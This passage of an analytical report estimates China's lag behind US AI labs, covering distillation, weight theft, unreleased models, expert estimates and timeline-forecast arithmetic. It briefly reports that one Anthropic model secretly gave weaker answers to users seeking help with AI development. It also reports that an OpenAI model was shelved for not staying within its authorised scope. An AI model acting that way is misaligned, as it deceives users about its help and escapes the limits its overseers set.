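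If the estimate is right, copying saves DeepSeek three to six months. CAISI measured a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months, so without copying the lag would be 11 to 14 months. The estimate is second-hand, and nobody has published the calculation behind it. But DeepSeek's employees know better than any outsider how much they rely on American outputs, and they apparently didn't expect to fall years behind without them.

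Blocking distillation would also take time to have its full effect. Even if Chinese progress stopped altogether, the lag would take three months to grow from six months to nine. Blocking distillation would not undo what copying has already contributed, either. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation gives the copier a better starting point for its next models.

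### Does China's position depend on copying?

The most commonly cited evidence that China's progress depends on copying American models is K3's uneven skills. K3 is strong at coding and agentic tasks, the same skills Anthropic says Chinese companies harvested from Claude, but weak at exploiting software flaws. In tests by the British and American institutes, K3 failed to gain full control of the target in all 41 tasks, while the leading American models succeeded in 20. The Decoder argues that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have had few examples of advanced hacking to learn from.

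But K3 may be weak at hacking simply because it trails American models. Like GLM-5.2, it is about level with those released before the April advances in hacking, and a company five months behind would probably have done badly even if it had copied nothing. The Decoder's explanation also doesn't account for K3's weakness in hard mathematics, a subject that no safety filter blocks. And if Anthropic is right that distilled skills spread to other subjects, a lack of hacking examples should matter less.

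GLM-5.3 is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu gave up on copying hacking skills from Fable because of Fable's safeguards and used another American company's model instead. Anthropic also cites a US government assessment that GLM-5.3 has the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model so far. Copying may have given the model hacking skills it lacked, although Zhipu could have improved it in other ways at the same time.

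Original Chinese research is the main evidence on the other side. A model's answers don't reveal its architecture, so Chinese companies can't get better designs through distillation:

- DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, from May 2024, compresses the record that a model keeps of the text it has already read. DeepSeek reported that this cut the memory needed by 93 per cent compared with its previous model.
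- DeepSeek V4's hybrid attention lets the model handle a million tokens at once with a fraction of the compute V3 needed. Chris McGuire, who is otherwise critical of DeepSeek, calls it a real engineering achievement in the Council on Foreign Relations article on V4. He takes it as a sign that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace in efficiency.
- Moonshot adapted Muon, a method of updating weights that Keller Jordan had introduced in the United States in 2024, to very large models. It reported needing only about half the compute of the usual method.

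DeepSeek also developed a cheaper way of learning by trial and error, called group relative policy optimisation, which it used for R1. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the group:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes answers like the correct one more likely. This works without a teacher model on problems whose answers can be checked.

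The timing also counts against the strongest version of the claim. The American agencies date the earliest campaigns to late 2024. By then, Chinese models had matched GPT-4 and come close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some earlier copying may have gone undetected, but Chinese companies could clearly follow closely before the alleged campaigns became large.

Copying therefore seems to help companies substantially when they can also do good research. The published evidence doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim that copying is "core".

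### How copying limits the follower

A company that relied entirely on copying one model could not surpass it. By copying several, it might combine their strengths and beat each of them on some tasks, but it would need advances of its own to get ahead overall. DeepSeek's paper on R1 similarly concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

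A copier also has to wait until it can use the teacher. Its lag behind the American laboratory is:

lag = time before the teacher's release + time to collect outputs + time to train and release the student

A copier's lag includes the time an American company keeps its model private. If that is two months and the remaining steps take three, the copier is five months behind. If the company keeps the model private for eight months instead, the lag grows to 11 months. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. A developer that didn't rely on copying wouldn't fall further behind when an American company delayed a release, and could eventually take the lead.

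Chinese companies both copy American models and do their own research, so longer delays in American releases would probably slow them without stopping them. How far they could advance during an American pause would also depend on the balance between the two.

### Stolen weights

By contrast, someone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself, including the skills that its developer's filters hide from ordinary users, and could take it before its release. China would no longer trail that model once a Chinese company could run it. The files are small enough to steal. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer in about six hours.

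There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese company obtaining the weights of a closed American frontier model. The White House memo of April 2026 concerned distillation campaigns, although the Washington Examiner describes it as accusing foreign entities of breaking into American networks to extract models. The memo acknowledges that the copies fall short of the originals, which would make no sense if the weights had been stolen. Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies likewise accuse Chinese companies of harvesting outputs. A successful theft might well stay secret, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

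Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

A single theft would not keep the lag at zero. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and the weights don't include the training data or the methods for building a successor. If the thief couldn't improve on the model, the lag would start growing again as soon as the American company finished a better one. But the thief could use the stolen model for AI research, or distil it without a limit on requests.

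## Unreleased models and the range of the true lag

Estimates of China's lag based on test scores compare models' release dates. If American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, the lag between their laboratories is longer than these estimates suggest.

### From release dates to laboratory dates

The holding time is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May. A Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good model on 1 November and releases it on 1 December. The public sees a lag of seven months, from May to December, but the laboratories were ten months apart, from January to November. In general:

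lag between laboratories = lag between releases + American holding time − Chinese holding time

With the numbers above, this is 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 months. If both sides held their models for the same time, the correction would be zero. If the Chinese company waited four months and the American one released its model at once, the laboratories would be only three months apart.

A change in holding times can also look like a change in the lag. Suppose the laboratories stay ten months apart and the Chinese holding time stays at one month. If the American holding time then grows from one month to four, the lag between releases falls from ten months to seven without China catching up. Scaling01 thinks something like this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success, because American companies held models back while they were unsure whether the law would let them release ones with strong hacking or weapons-related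 skills.

The formula uses the holding time of the American model that China has just matched, which is usually not the newest one. K3 roughly matched GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from February 2026, so the months Anthropic held back Mythos Preview don't affect K3's lag. Those months will count when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview.

### How long American companies wait

Mythos Preview has the best-documented holding time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, employees received an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. On 7 April Anthropic offered the model to a few partners for defensive security work and ruled out a general release.

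The public first got a model of this class with Claude Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards. Scaling01 says it launched 37 days before K3, which would be 9 June, while the Japanese report on K3 gives 1 July. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model of this class three and a half to four months before the public did. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 seem about equally capable, since scaling01 puts them at 161 and 160 on the ECI. But Anthropic probably improved the early version before April, so three and a half months may be slightly too long.

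Other models have probably been held for less time before release. In mid-July scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1 had finished training, and Anthropic released it on 1 September. If the guess was right, Anthropic held the model for at least six weeks.

Some of a model's capabilities can remain unavailable to the public even after its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model with different safeguards, and that the version for general use won't do certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker answers to users who asked for help building highly capable AI, without telling them. Anthropic has since changed this, but until it did, tests of the public version could have underrated the model at work that helps a company build its next one.

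Some models may never be released. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 27 October the older GPT-6 Astra was still OpenAI's highest entry in the Artificial Analysis (2026) index. Because a shelved model has no release date, public tests will show its level of ability only when another American model reaches it. OpenAI can still learn from the shelved model in the meantime, though it may not be able to trust the model with much work.

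People who argue that the American lead is larger than released models show often cite Tang Jie, a Chinese scientist who co-founded Zhipu. He spoke in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing, and eWeek quotes him as saying that the gap may be growing because American companies have "many models that they have not released".

The translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) instead has Tang saying the gap might be widening because American models "are mostly still closed-source". That is a weaker claim, since outsiders can test a closed model as soon as its developer sells access to it. He was warning people excited about China's open models that the best American ones are not open. His remark is therefore poor evidence of how long developers hold models before releasing them, and he would have no inside knowledge of that anyway.

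### How long Chinese companies wait

Chinese companies have strong reasons to release models quickly. Tang described Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot as constantly overtaking one another, and claimed first place for his company's GLM-4.5 only "on that particular day". A company that waited two months might find its model outdated. There are few public records of when Chinese companies finish their models, so one month is a guess at how long they wait before release.

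A delay in publishing the weights doesn't count as holding time if people can already use the model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service before publishing the weights, which it promised to release by 4 November, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Artificial Analysis had tested the model by then.

The same goes for the recent turn to closed models. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba sells access to its larger Qwen 4 but keeps the weights private. Testers can still measure it, but a comparison of open and closed models would group it with the American models. The China scholar Rogier Creemers told DW that Chinese models were quite open "for the time being". If more companies follow Alibaba, the gap between open and closed models will become a worse measure of the gap between the countries.

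A secret state project would be a bigger problem for the estimates, because its models might never be released. China has enough chips for one. Training a model like Grok 4 in five months takes about 100,000 H100s, a twentieth of the roughly two million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. But Chinese companies would notice the loss of so many chips, and the project would have to recruit from the same few laboratories. There seems to be no public evidence of such a project. A small allowance for the possibility is reasonable, but only a very successful project would offset the American holding time.

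### What informed people say

Public figures rarely explain how they arrived at their estimates of the lag. Tuquero traces four well-known remarks to their sources: a Bloomberg interview with Demis Hassabis, the Bg2 podcast with Jensen Huang, a Business Insider article on David Sacks and an email from Matt Sheehan. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, gave his estimate to Reuters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's estimate comes second-hand from *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that doesn't quote him or mention the occasion.

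Two later remarks concern open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared open models with closed ones in September. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, compared Chinese open-weight models with Western ones in an interview for NDTV's *US vs China AI War*.

| Date and original source | Speaker | Estimate of China's lag | What he or it compared | Interest |
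|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Reuters | Kai-Fu Lee | 3 months in some core technologies, ahead in others | The two countries' technology | Runs a Chinese AI company |
| June 2025, Business Insider | David Sacks, White House | 3 to 6 months | Chinese and American models | Was arguing that strict chip controls may backfire |
| September 2025, Bg2 podcast | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "nanoseconds" | The two countries in general | Wants to sell chips to China |
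| 10 January 2026, AGI-Next | Tang Jie, Zhipu | No figure; may be widening | Chinese open and American closed models | Competes with American companies |
| 20 January 2026, Bloomberg | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 6 months | Chinese and American models | Competes with Chinese companies |
| 21 January 2026, email | Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | 6 to 18 months | Time to match each new best American model | None obvious |
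| April 2026, occasion not given | Scott Bessent, US Treasury | Perhaps as little as 3 to 6 months | The two countries in general | Member of the US government |
| 16 April 2026, House committee | Kyle Chan, Brookings | "several months or more" | Benchmark results | None obvious |
| 15 July 2026, Wall Street Journal | Anthropic's head of national-security policy | 6 to 9 months | The American lead in general | His company wants export controls |
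| July 2026, own blog | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3 and earlier American models on the ECI | Independent |
| September 2026, own report | Mozilla | 4.4 months | Open and closed models, by length of task | Campaigns for open models |
| November 2026, NDTV | Arvind Krishna, IBM | No figure for the frontier; China 6 months ahead in open-weight models | Chinese and Western open-weight models | IBM publishes open-weight models |

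The estimates differ mostly because people compared different things. Sheehan's range is longer than most because he estimated the forward-looking lag, the time China takes to match a new American model. Krishna's estimate of six months is shorter because he left out the closed models that put the United States ahead. He also told NDTV that the United States would probably keep its lead in advanced research.

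The speakers' interests are a reason for caution, especially with the lowest figures. Huang wants permission to sell more chips, and Sacks used his estimate to argue against tight controls. Anthropic, which campaigns for those controls, gives one of the highest figures.

Of the people in the table, Hassabis and Anthropic's policy head are the most likely to know about unreleased American models, though each probably knows only about his own company's. Neither said whether his estimate included them. Their estimates of six months and six to nine months are only slightly higher than outsiders' measurements. This is weak evidence against a very large hidden lead, though Hassabis spoke before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview.

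### A range for late 2026

A single range has to combine the uncertainty from errors in test scores, the choice of benchmarks, differences between subjects, and holding times. Seven months is a reasonable starting point, because K3's lag on the ECI had grown to 6.8 months by 1 September and CAISI's last overall estimate was six months. Both countries have released better models since then.

The margins below are judgements, each meant to hold about two times in three. The second row covers both benchmarks and subjects because much of the difference between benchmarks' results comes from their subjects.

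| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the estimate | Margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in test scores | none | 1.5 months | K3's 90 per cent interval spans 5 ECI points, or about four months of progress |
| Choice of benchmarks and subjects | none | 2 months | K3's lag ran from seven weeks on one index to more than seven months in mathematics |
| Holding times | +2 months | 1.5 months | About one to four months for American companies, up to one for Chinese ones |

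The central estimate is 7 + 2 = 9 months. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.5² + 2² + 1.5²) = √8.5 ≈ 2.9 months

The lag between laboratories in late 2026 is therefore probably between six and 12 months. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 15 per cent chance that the lag is longer than a year. If all the errors were in the same direction, the lag could be as short as four months or as long as 14.

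The true lag is more likely to be above nine months than below, because tests that companies can prepare for tend to overstate Chinese models' abilities. In late October Artificial Analysis moved 60 per cent of its index to tests with private questions or answers, and the gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. ITHome attributes this to the new tests rather than to worse models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67 per cent. But it scored 37 per cent on a refined set of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent.

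The lag in hacking skills also fits the range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware reported a gap in overall intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but its comparison probably came from this finding. If so, it can't confirm a similar lag in other subjects. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 but used different tests, so the two results don't show that the cyber lag has grown.

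For the forward-looking lag, a year is closer to the middle of the range. On scaling01's trend line, China reaches Mythos Preview's level 11 months after the model's announcement. Counting from the day Anthropic's employees started using the model adds about six weeks. Subtracting the one month that Chinese laboratories hold their own models before release leaves a lag of a little over 11 months between laboratories. The same corrections give about nine months on the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone.

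### The lag when transformative AI arrives

The lag has changed too much for anyone to assume it will stay the same. In Epoch's data it fell from 14 months in May 2024 to just over four in January 2025, then rose to almost eight by July 2026, just before K3. News reports can make it look even less stable. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence's score gap reached a record low in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of 3 per cent on 9 October. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware warned of a nine-month lag.

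Extending the trends gives conflicting results on whether China will catch up. On Artificial Analysis's older index, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI they never do.

Mozilla's estimates also imply that open models will catch up with closed ones. Mozilla calculates that the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, measured in human working time, doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At the closed models' rate, a lag of 4.4 months is 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings. Open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 doublings a month, so they would catch up after about 11 months, in the summer of 2027.

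But this date depends almost entirely on the figure of 5.5 months, so the trend can't support a forecast. Scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models in software engineering at about four months. If that figure is right for closed models and Mozilla's is right for open ones, open models would need about 14 years to catch up.

Several factors could widen the lag over the next few years. The limits on renting chips and the defences against distillation have only begun to take effect. American companies also have more staff. According to Qian, DeepSeek employed about a twentieth as many people as Anthropic at the end of 2025. She also doubts that data will help China much. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. The next American models may also be much larger. Scaling01 repeats a rumour that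 Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as K3.

Other factors could narrow the lag, especially in the 2030s. Chan cites a report that Chinese factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts its chips. A lab in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines that China can't import, though it is probably years from practical use.

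How quickly China could follow the United States to transformative AI depends largely on what the last step turns out to be. If it is an idea that others can copy, China could follow quickly. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, told the AGI-Next conference that Chinese teams can usually work out a method within months once someone has proved that it works, according to ChinaTalk. If the last step is much more computing, China's chip shortage would delay it for longer. If it requires a risky new line of research, China could also be slow, because in Yao's view too few people there are willing to try one.

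Few people have published probabilities for any of this. eWeek reported that at AGI-Next, leading Chinese researchers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, and one called even that highly optimistic. Yao was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese by then.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how uncertainty grows with time. Suppose the lag is nine months now and moves up or down at random by about three months in a typical year, with no tendency in either direction. After n years the margin is:

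√(8.5 + 9n) months

The 8.5 is the square of today's margin, and the 9 is the square of the yearly movement.

| Date | Range that holds two times in three | Chance of a lag longer than a year | Chance that China is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 6 to 12 months | 15% | under 1% |
| Late 2028 | 4 to 14 months | 28% | 4% |
| Late 2030 | 2 to 16 months | 33% | 9% |
| Late 2034 | 0 to 18 months | 37% | 16% |

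The yearly movement of three months is an assumption, based more on the fairly quiet period since early 2025 than on the big drop before it. If the movement is five months instead, the chance that China is ahead in late 2034 rises to 27 per cent. The model also leaves out the forces described above, most of which favour the United States in the short run. If transformative AI arrives before 2030, the central estimate of the lag should therefore probably be somewhat higher than nine months. That makes a year a reasonable round number for this decade, though little more than a placeholder for the mid-2030s.

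### Whether China is trying to build it

All of this assumes that China has the same goal as the United States. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy rather than to achieve AGI. He pointed to the 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, which promote AI in manufacturing, healthcare, research and public services. Robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture-capital fund. Chan compares one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to make China self-sufficient in chips.

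The leaders of China's AI companies describe a more ambitious goal, AGI. At AGI-Next, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, argued that giving up on developing AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Tang said that Zhipu's researchers had paused two successful lines of work in 2019 to concentrate on large models, and called AGI a goal that requires long-term investment. Stating grand aims helps their companies attract money and staff, but these companies have also built some of China's best models. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, although he thinks Chinese industry as a whole is more concerned with efficiency and practical use.

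The two accounts are compatible, because one concerns the government and the other companies. Private companies set the pace in China, as they do in the United States, so official plans are a poor guide to how close Chinese laboratories will get. The government still influences the lag through its control of chips and money. By keeping Nvidia's H200s out of the mainland, Beijing has shown it will accept slower progress in models for the sake of its own chip industry. It could reverse that decision quickly if it came to believe AGI was near.

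A focus on practical use doesn't rule out transformative AI either, since the term refers to a change in the economy and society. Krishna thinks China is already ahead in everyday uses such as customer service and autonomous machines. If Chinese companies adopt new models faster than American companies do, the economic change could reach China less than a year after it reaches the United States, even if Chinese models trail by a year.

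## How a one-year lag moves a timeline forecast

Let A be the date on which the United States reaches transformative AI and L the lag in years. Then:

Chinese date = A + L

first arrival = the earlier of A and A + L

Nobody knows A, so it stands for a distribution of possible dates rather than a single date. L can be negative, in which case China arrives first.

### A lag of exactly one year

If L is always 1, China never arrives first, so first arrival is simply A. China's distribution has the same shape as the American one but lies a year later:

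P(China by year t) = P(United States by year t − 1)

China's median is therefore exactly a year later than the American median in every forecast, but the lag's effect on the chance of arrival by a particular date varies. The table applies a one-year lag to two invented forecasts. Both are normal (bell-shaped) curves, with about two-thirds of the probability within one standard deviation of the centre. All dates refer to the start of the year.

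| Arrival by | United States, centre 2032, deviation 5 years | China | United States, centre 2029, deviation 1.5 years | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 21% | 16% | 25% | 9% |
| 2030 | 34% | 27% | 75% | 50% |
| 2032 | 50% | 42% | 98% | 91% |
| 2035 | 73% | 66% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In the wide forecast, the American centre is 2032 and the Chinese centre is 2033. The year 2030 is 0.4 standard deviations before the American centre and 0.6 before the Chinese one, so under a normal curve the chance of transformative AI by 2030 is 34 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. In the narrow forecast, 2030 is 0.67 standard deviations after the American centre and exactly at the Chinese one, so the chance is 75 per cent for the United States and 50 per cent for China.

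With a one-year lag, China's chance of reaching transformative AI by a given date is the American chance minus the probability that the United States gets there in the last year before that date. A forecaster who spreads the probability over decades puts little of it in any one year, so the lag barely lowers China's chance. If most of the probability falls within three or four years, any one of those years can hold a quarter of it, so the lag can lower China's chance much more.

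For a normal curve the loss is greatest near the centre, where it is roughly

0.4 × lag ÷ standard deviation

This gives 8 percentage points for the wide forecast and about 27 for the narrow one, though the exact maximum for the narrow one is 26 because the curve bends within the year. Far from the centre, the loss is smaller in points but can be larger in proportion. In the narrow forecast, a year's lag cuts the chance of arrival by 2028 by 16 points, which is almost two-thirds of the American figure. The lag therefore matters to someone who worries mainly about very early arrival, even where the loss in points is small.

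Real forecasts aren't normal curves. The AI Futures Project describes its own forecast distribution as skewed, with a long tail of late dates. A normal curve also puts some probability on dates that have already passed. For the wide forecast above, that share is about 15 per cent as of late November 2026. The rule works for a curve of any shape, because it uses only the probability in the year before the date in question.

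### Drawing the two dates separately

The lag could also turn out much longer than a year, or reverse. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, an early attempt to account for this, the blogger niplav (2024) simulated a race between the two countries by drawing random values for every uncertain quantity.

niplav forecast the American date for transformative AI by combining two normal distributions. The main one, with 70 per cent of the weight, was centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of five years, and the other was centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 20 years. niplav believed China was only about a year behind, so moved both centres one year later for the Chinese date. But the code drew the two dates independently, so a single draw could put the United States in 2033 and China in 2070, or the other way round.

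The simulation produced an average date of 2043 for China and 2044 for the United States, although niplav had made China the slower country. The curves it drew from have exact averages of 2043.5 for China and 2042.5 for the United States. Chance variation in the draws was presumably large enough to hide the one-year lag, but niplav admitted not knowing why the order had reversed.

A reader objected that the two dates shouldn't be independent. It would be better, though still inaccurate, to draw the American date first and then add a random lag L, with a mean of one year and a standard deviation of one year, to get China's date.

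niplav conceded part of this in the post, explaining that much of the spread in a timeline distribution comes from uncertainty about facts that are the same in both countries, such as how much computing power transformative AI requires. Drawing the dates separately can pair a US date from a scenario where transformative AI is hard with a Chinese date from one where it's easy.

### How much earlier does China make first arrival?

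First arrival can also be written as

first arrival = A + (L if L is negative, otherwise 0)

China therefore brings first arrival forward only when it wins, and only by as much as it wins by. If L follows a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, then:

chance that China is first = Φ(−m/s)

average time by which first arrival moves forward = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Φ(x) is the share of the area under the standard normal curve that lies to the left of x, and φ(x) is the curve's height at x.

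In the reader's version, m and s are both 1. Φ(−1) is 0.159, so China is first 16 per cent of the time. φ(1) is 0.242, and 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083 years, or one month. Multiplying China's 16 per cent chance of being first by its average lead when it is first, about six months, gives the same result.

At parity with the same noise, m is 0, so China arrives first half the time and the first arrival comes φ(0) = 0.399 years earlier, or about five months. The shift is small because two evenly matched countries would usually arrive close together.

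If the dates when the United States and China reach transformative AI are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of five years, then the lag between them, L, has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07 years. If China's mean date is one year later, China is first with probability Φ(−1/7.07), or 44 per cent. The expected date of first arrival is 7.07 × 0.395 − 0.444 = 2.35 years earlier than the mean US date.

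| Assumption about the Chinese date | Deviation of the lag | China is first | Average Chinese lead when it is first | First arrival moves forward by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American date plus one year, with noise | 1 year | 16% | 6 months | 1 month |
| American date, with the same noise | 1 year | 50% | 10 months | 5 months |
| Independent, deviations of 5 years, means a year apart | 7.1 years | 44% | 5.3 years | 2.3 years |
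| Independent, with niplav's original curves | 23 years | 47% | 16 years | 7.6 years |

The fourth column shows the problem with assuming that the two countries' timelines are independent. With niplav's original curves, China gets transformative AI first almost half the time, and in those cases it leads the United States by an average of 16 years. Nobody who thinks China is a year behind believes this. Chinese companies have followed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and good ideas spread between the two countries within months.

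Independence also implies that China's entry into the race brings first arrival forward much more when the forecaster is more uncertain. If both standard deviations rise from five years to ten, China's entry brings first arrival forward by more than five years, even though nothing has changed in either country.

The reader's assumption is the defensible one. If the American date has a standard deviation of five years, the assumption implies a correlation of 0.98 between the American and Chinese dates. The correlation is that high only because the American date is much more uncertain than the lag. Even a correlation of 0.9 would give the lag a standard deviation of 2.2 years. China would then be first 33 per cent of the time, and the expected first arrival would be about six months earlier than the expected American date.

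A deviation of one year is probably too large for this decade. If the lag is an estimated nine months and drifts by about three months a year, the deviation in late 2030 is less than seven months, and first arrival moves forward by about a week. For late 2034, first arrival moves forward by about three weeks. Copying and theft also can't push the lag below zero. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that China could probably steal the method for training an American AI able to replace human researchers. That would bring China's date much further forward without changing first arrival.

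The lag may also depend on A, a possibility the reader's version leaves out. Another commenter on niplav's post pointed out that if transformative AI requires far more computing power than today's models use, China's shortage of chips could put it further behind. The lag would then be longest in scenarios where America arrives late. Growth in China's own chip production would tend to shorten the lag in those scenarios. Neither effect changes the forecast for first arrival unless it makes China likely to arrive first in some of them.

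Uncertainty about the lag has a somewhat larger effect on China's own date. In the narrow forecast above, a lag of exactly one year gives China a 9 per cent chance of reaching transformative AI by 2028. Including the reader's uncertainty about the lag raises that chance to 13 per cent. The median stays at 2030, but both early and late arrival become more likely.

### What independence did to the race model

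In niplav's simulation, whether racing is worthwhile depends partly on each country's chance of winning. niplav assigns a value of 0 to human extinction and 1 to transformative AI built by an international consortium. After accounting for the risk of catastrophe, niplav's guesses imply an average value of about 0.86 if the United States wins a race, 0.64 if China wins a race, and 0.72 if the United States stays out and China proceeds alone.

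With independent dates, China wins 47 per cent of races and a race is worth about 0.75, slightly more than staying out. If China wins only 16 per cent, a race is worth about 0.82, so the advantage of racing over staying out roughly triples. An American campaign for the consortium would need about a 12 per cent chance of success to match racing with independent dates, and about 38 per cent with the reader's correction. The post's headline condition, a chance of at least 20 per cent, lies between the two.

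In reply to the objection, niplav later made the Chinese date depend on the American one and reported no perceptible change in the values. This is hard to reconcile with the post's averages. Whether the two dates are independent or linked can change the answer to a policy question, even with the same one-year lag.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, best known for a scenario called AI 2027, updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Its members forecast several milestones:

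- An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

TED-AI is the closest of these to transformative AI in this report's sense, but it isn't the same, since a company could have a TED-AI before the economy had changed much.

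In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent.

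The November change shortened the forecast mainly because of a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that rate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's estimate.

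Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He quotes Lifland saying that his median for this milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027. One report therefore moved Lifland's median by about three years, three times the assumed Chinese lag.

With timelines this short, though, a one-year lag matters a great deal for China's own date. If the lag is exactly one year, China's chance of a TED-AI before 2028 equals the American chance before 2027, a date only seven weeks after the forecast appeared. The lag cuts China's chance from between 35 and 65 per cent to almost nothing. With a nine-month lag, China could still have a TED-AI before 2028 if the United States had one before April 2027. If the American probability were spread evenly over 2027, China's chance would be 9 to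 16 per cent. The actual chance would be lower, since most of the American probability presumably falls late in the year.

The same rule applies within a single forecast. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. The probability rises by an average of about 18 percentage points a year before 2030 and four a year after that. A one-year lag would therefore lower China's chance of having an automated coder by January 2030 from 60 per cent to perhaps 42, but its chance by January 2035 only from 80 per cent to about 76.

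The AI Futures forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Their dates are for the first company to reach each milestone, whatever country it is in.

### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, has one question on when someone will devise, test and announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and another, with stricter conditions, on the first general one. In late October 2026, the median forecasts were September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the general one. The lower quartile for the weaker system was 23 September 2026, which had already passed, so forecasters evidently thought there was about a one-in-four chance that a system meeting the conditions existed by then.

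The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, from a survey in April and May.

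The table shows the effect of a one-year lag if each forecast is read as a forecast for the United States. The last column gives China's chance of having transformative AI by the date when the American chance reaches 50 per cent, assuming that probability rises evenly between the published points.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Middle half | Width of middle half | China's chance by the median date |
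|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 3.1 years | just under 25% |
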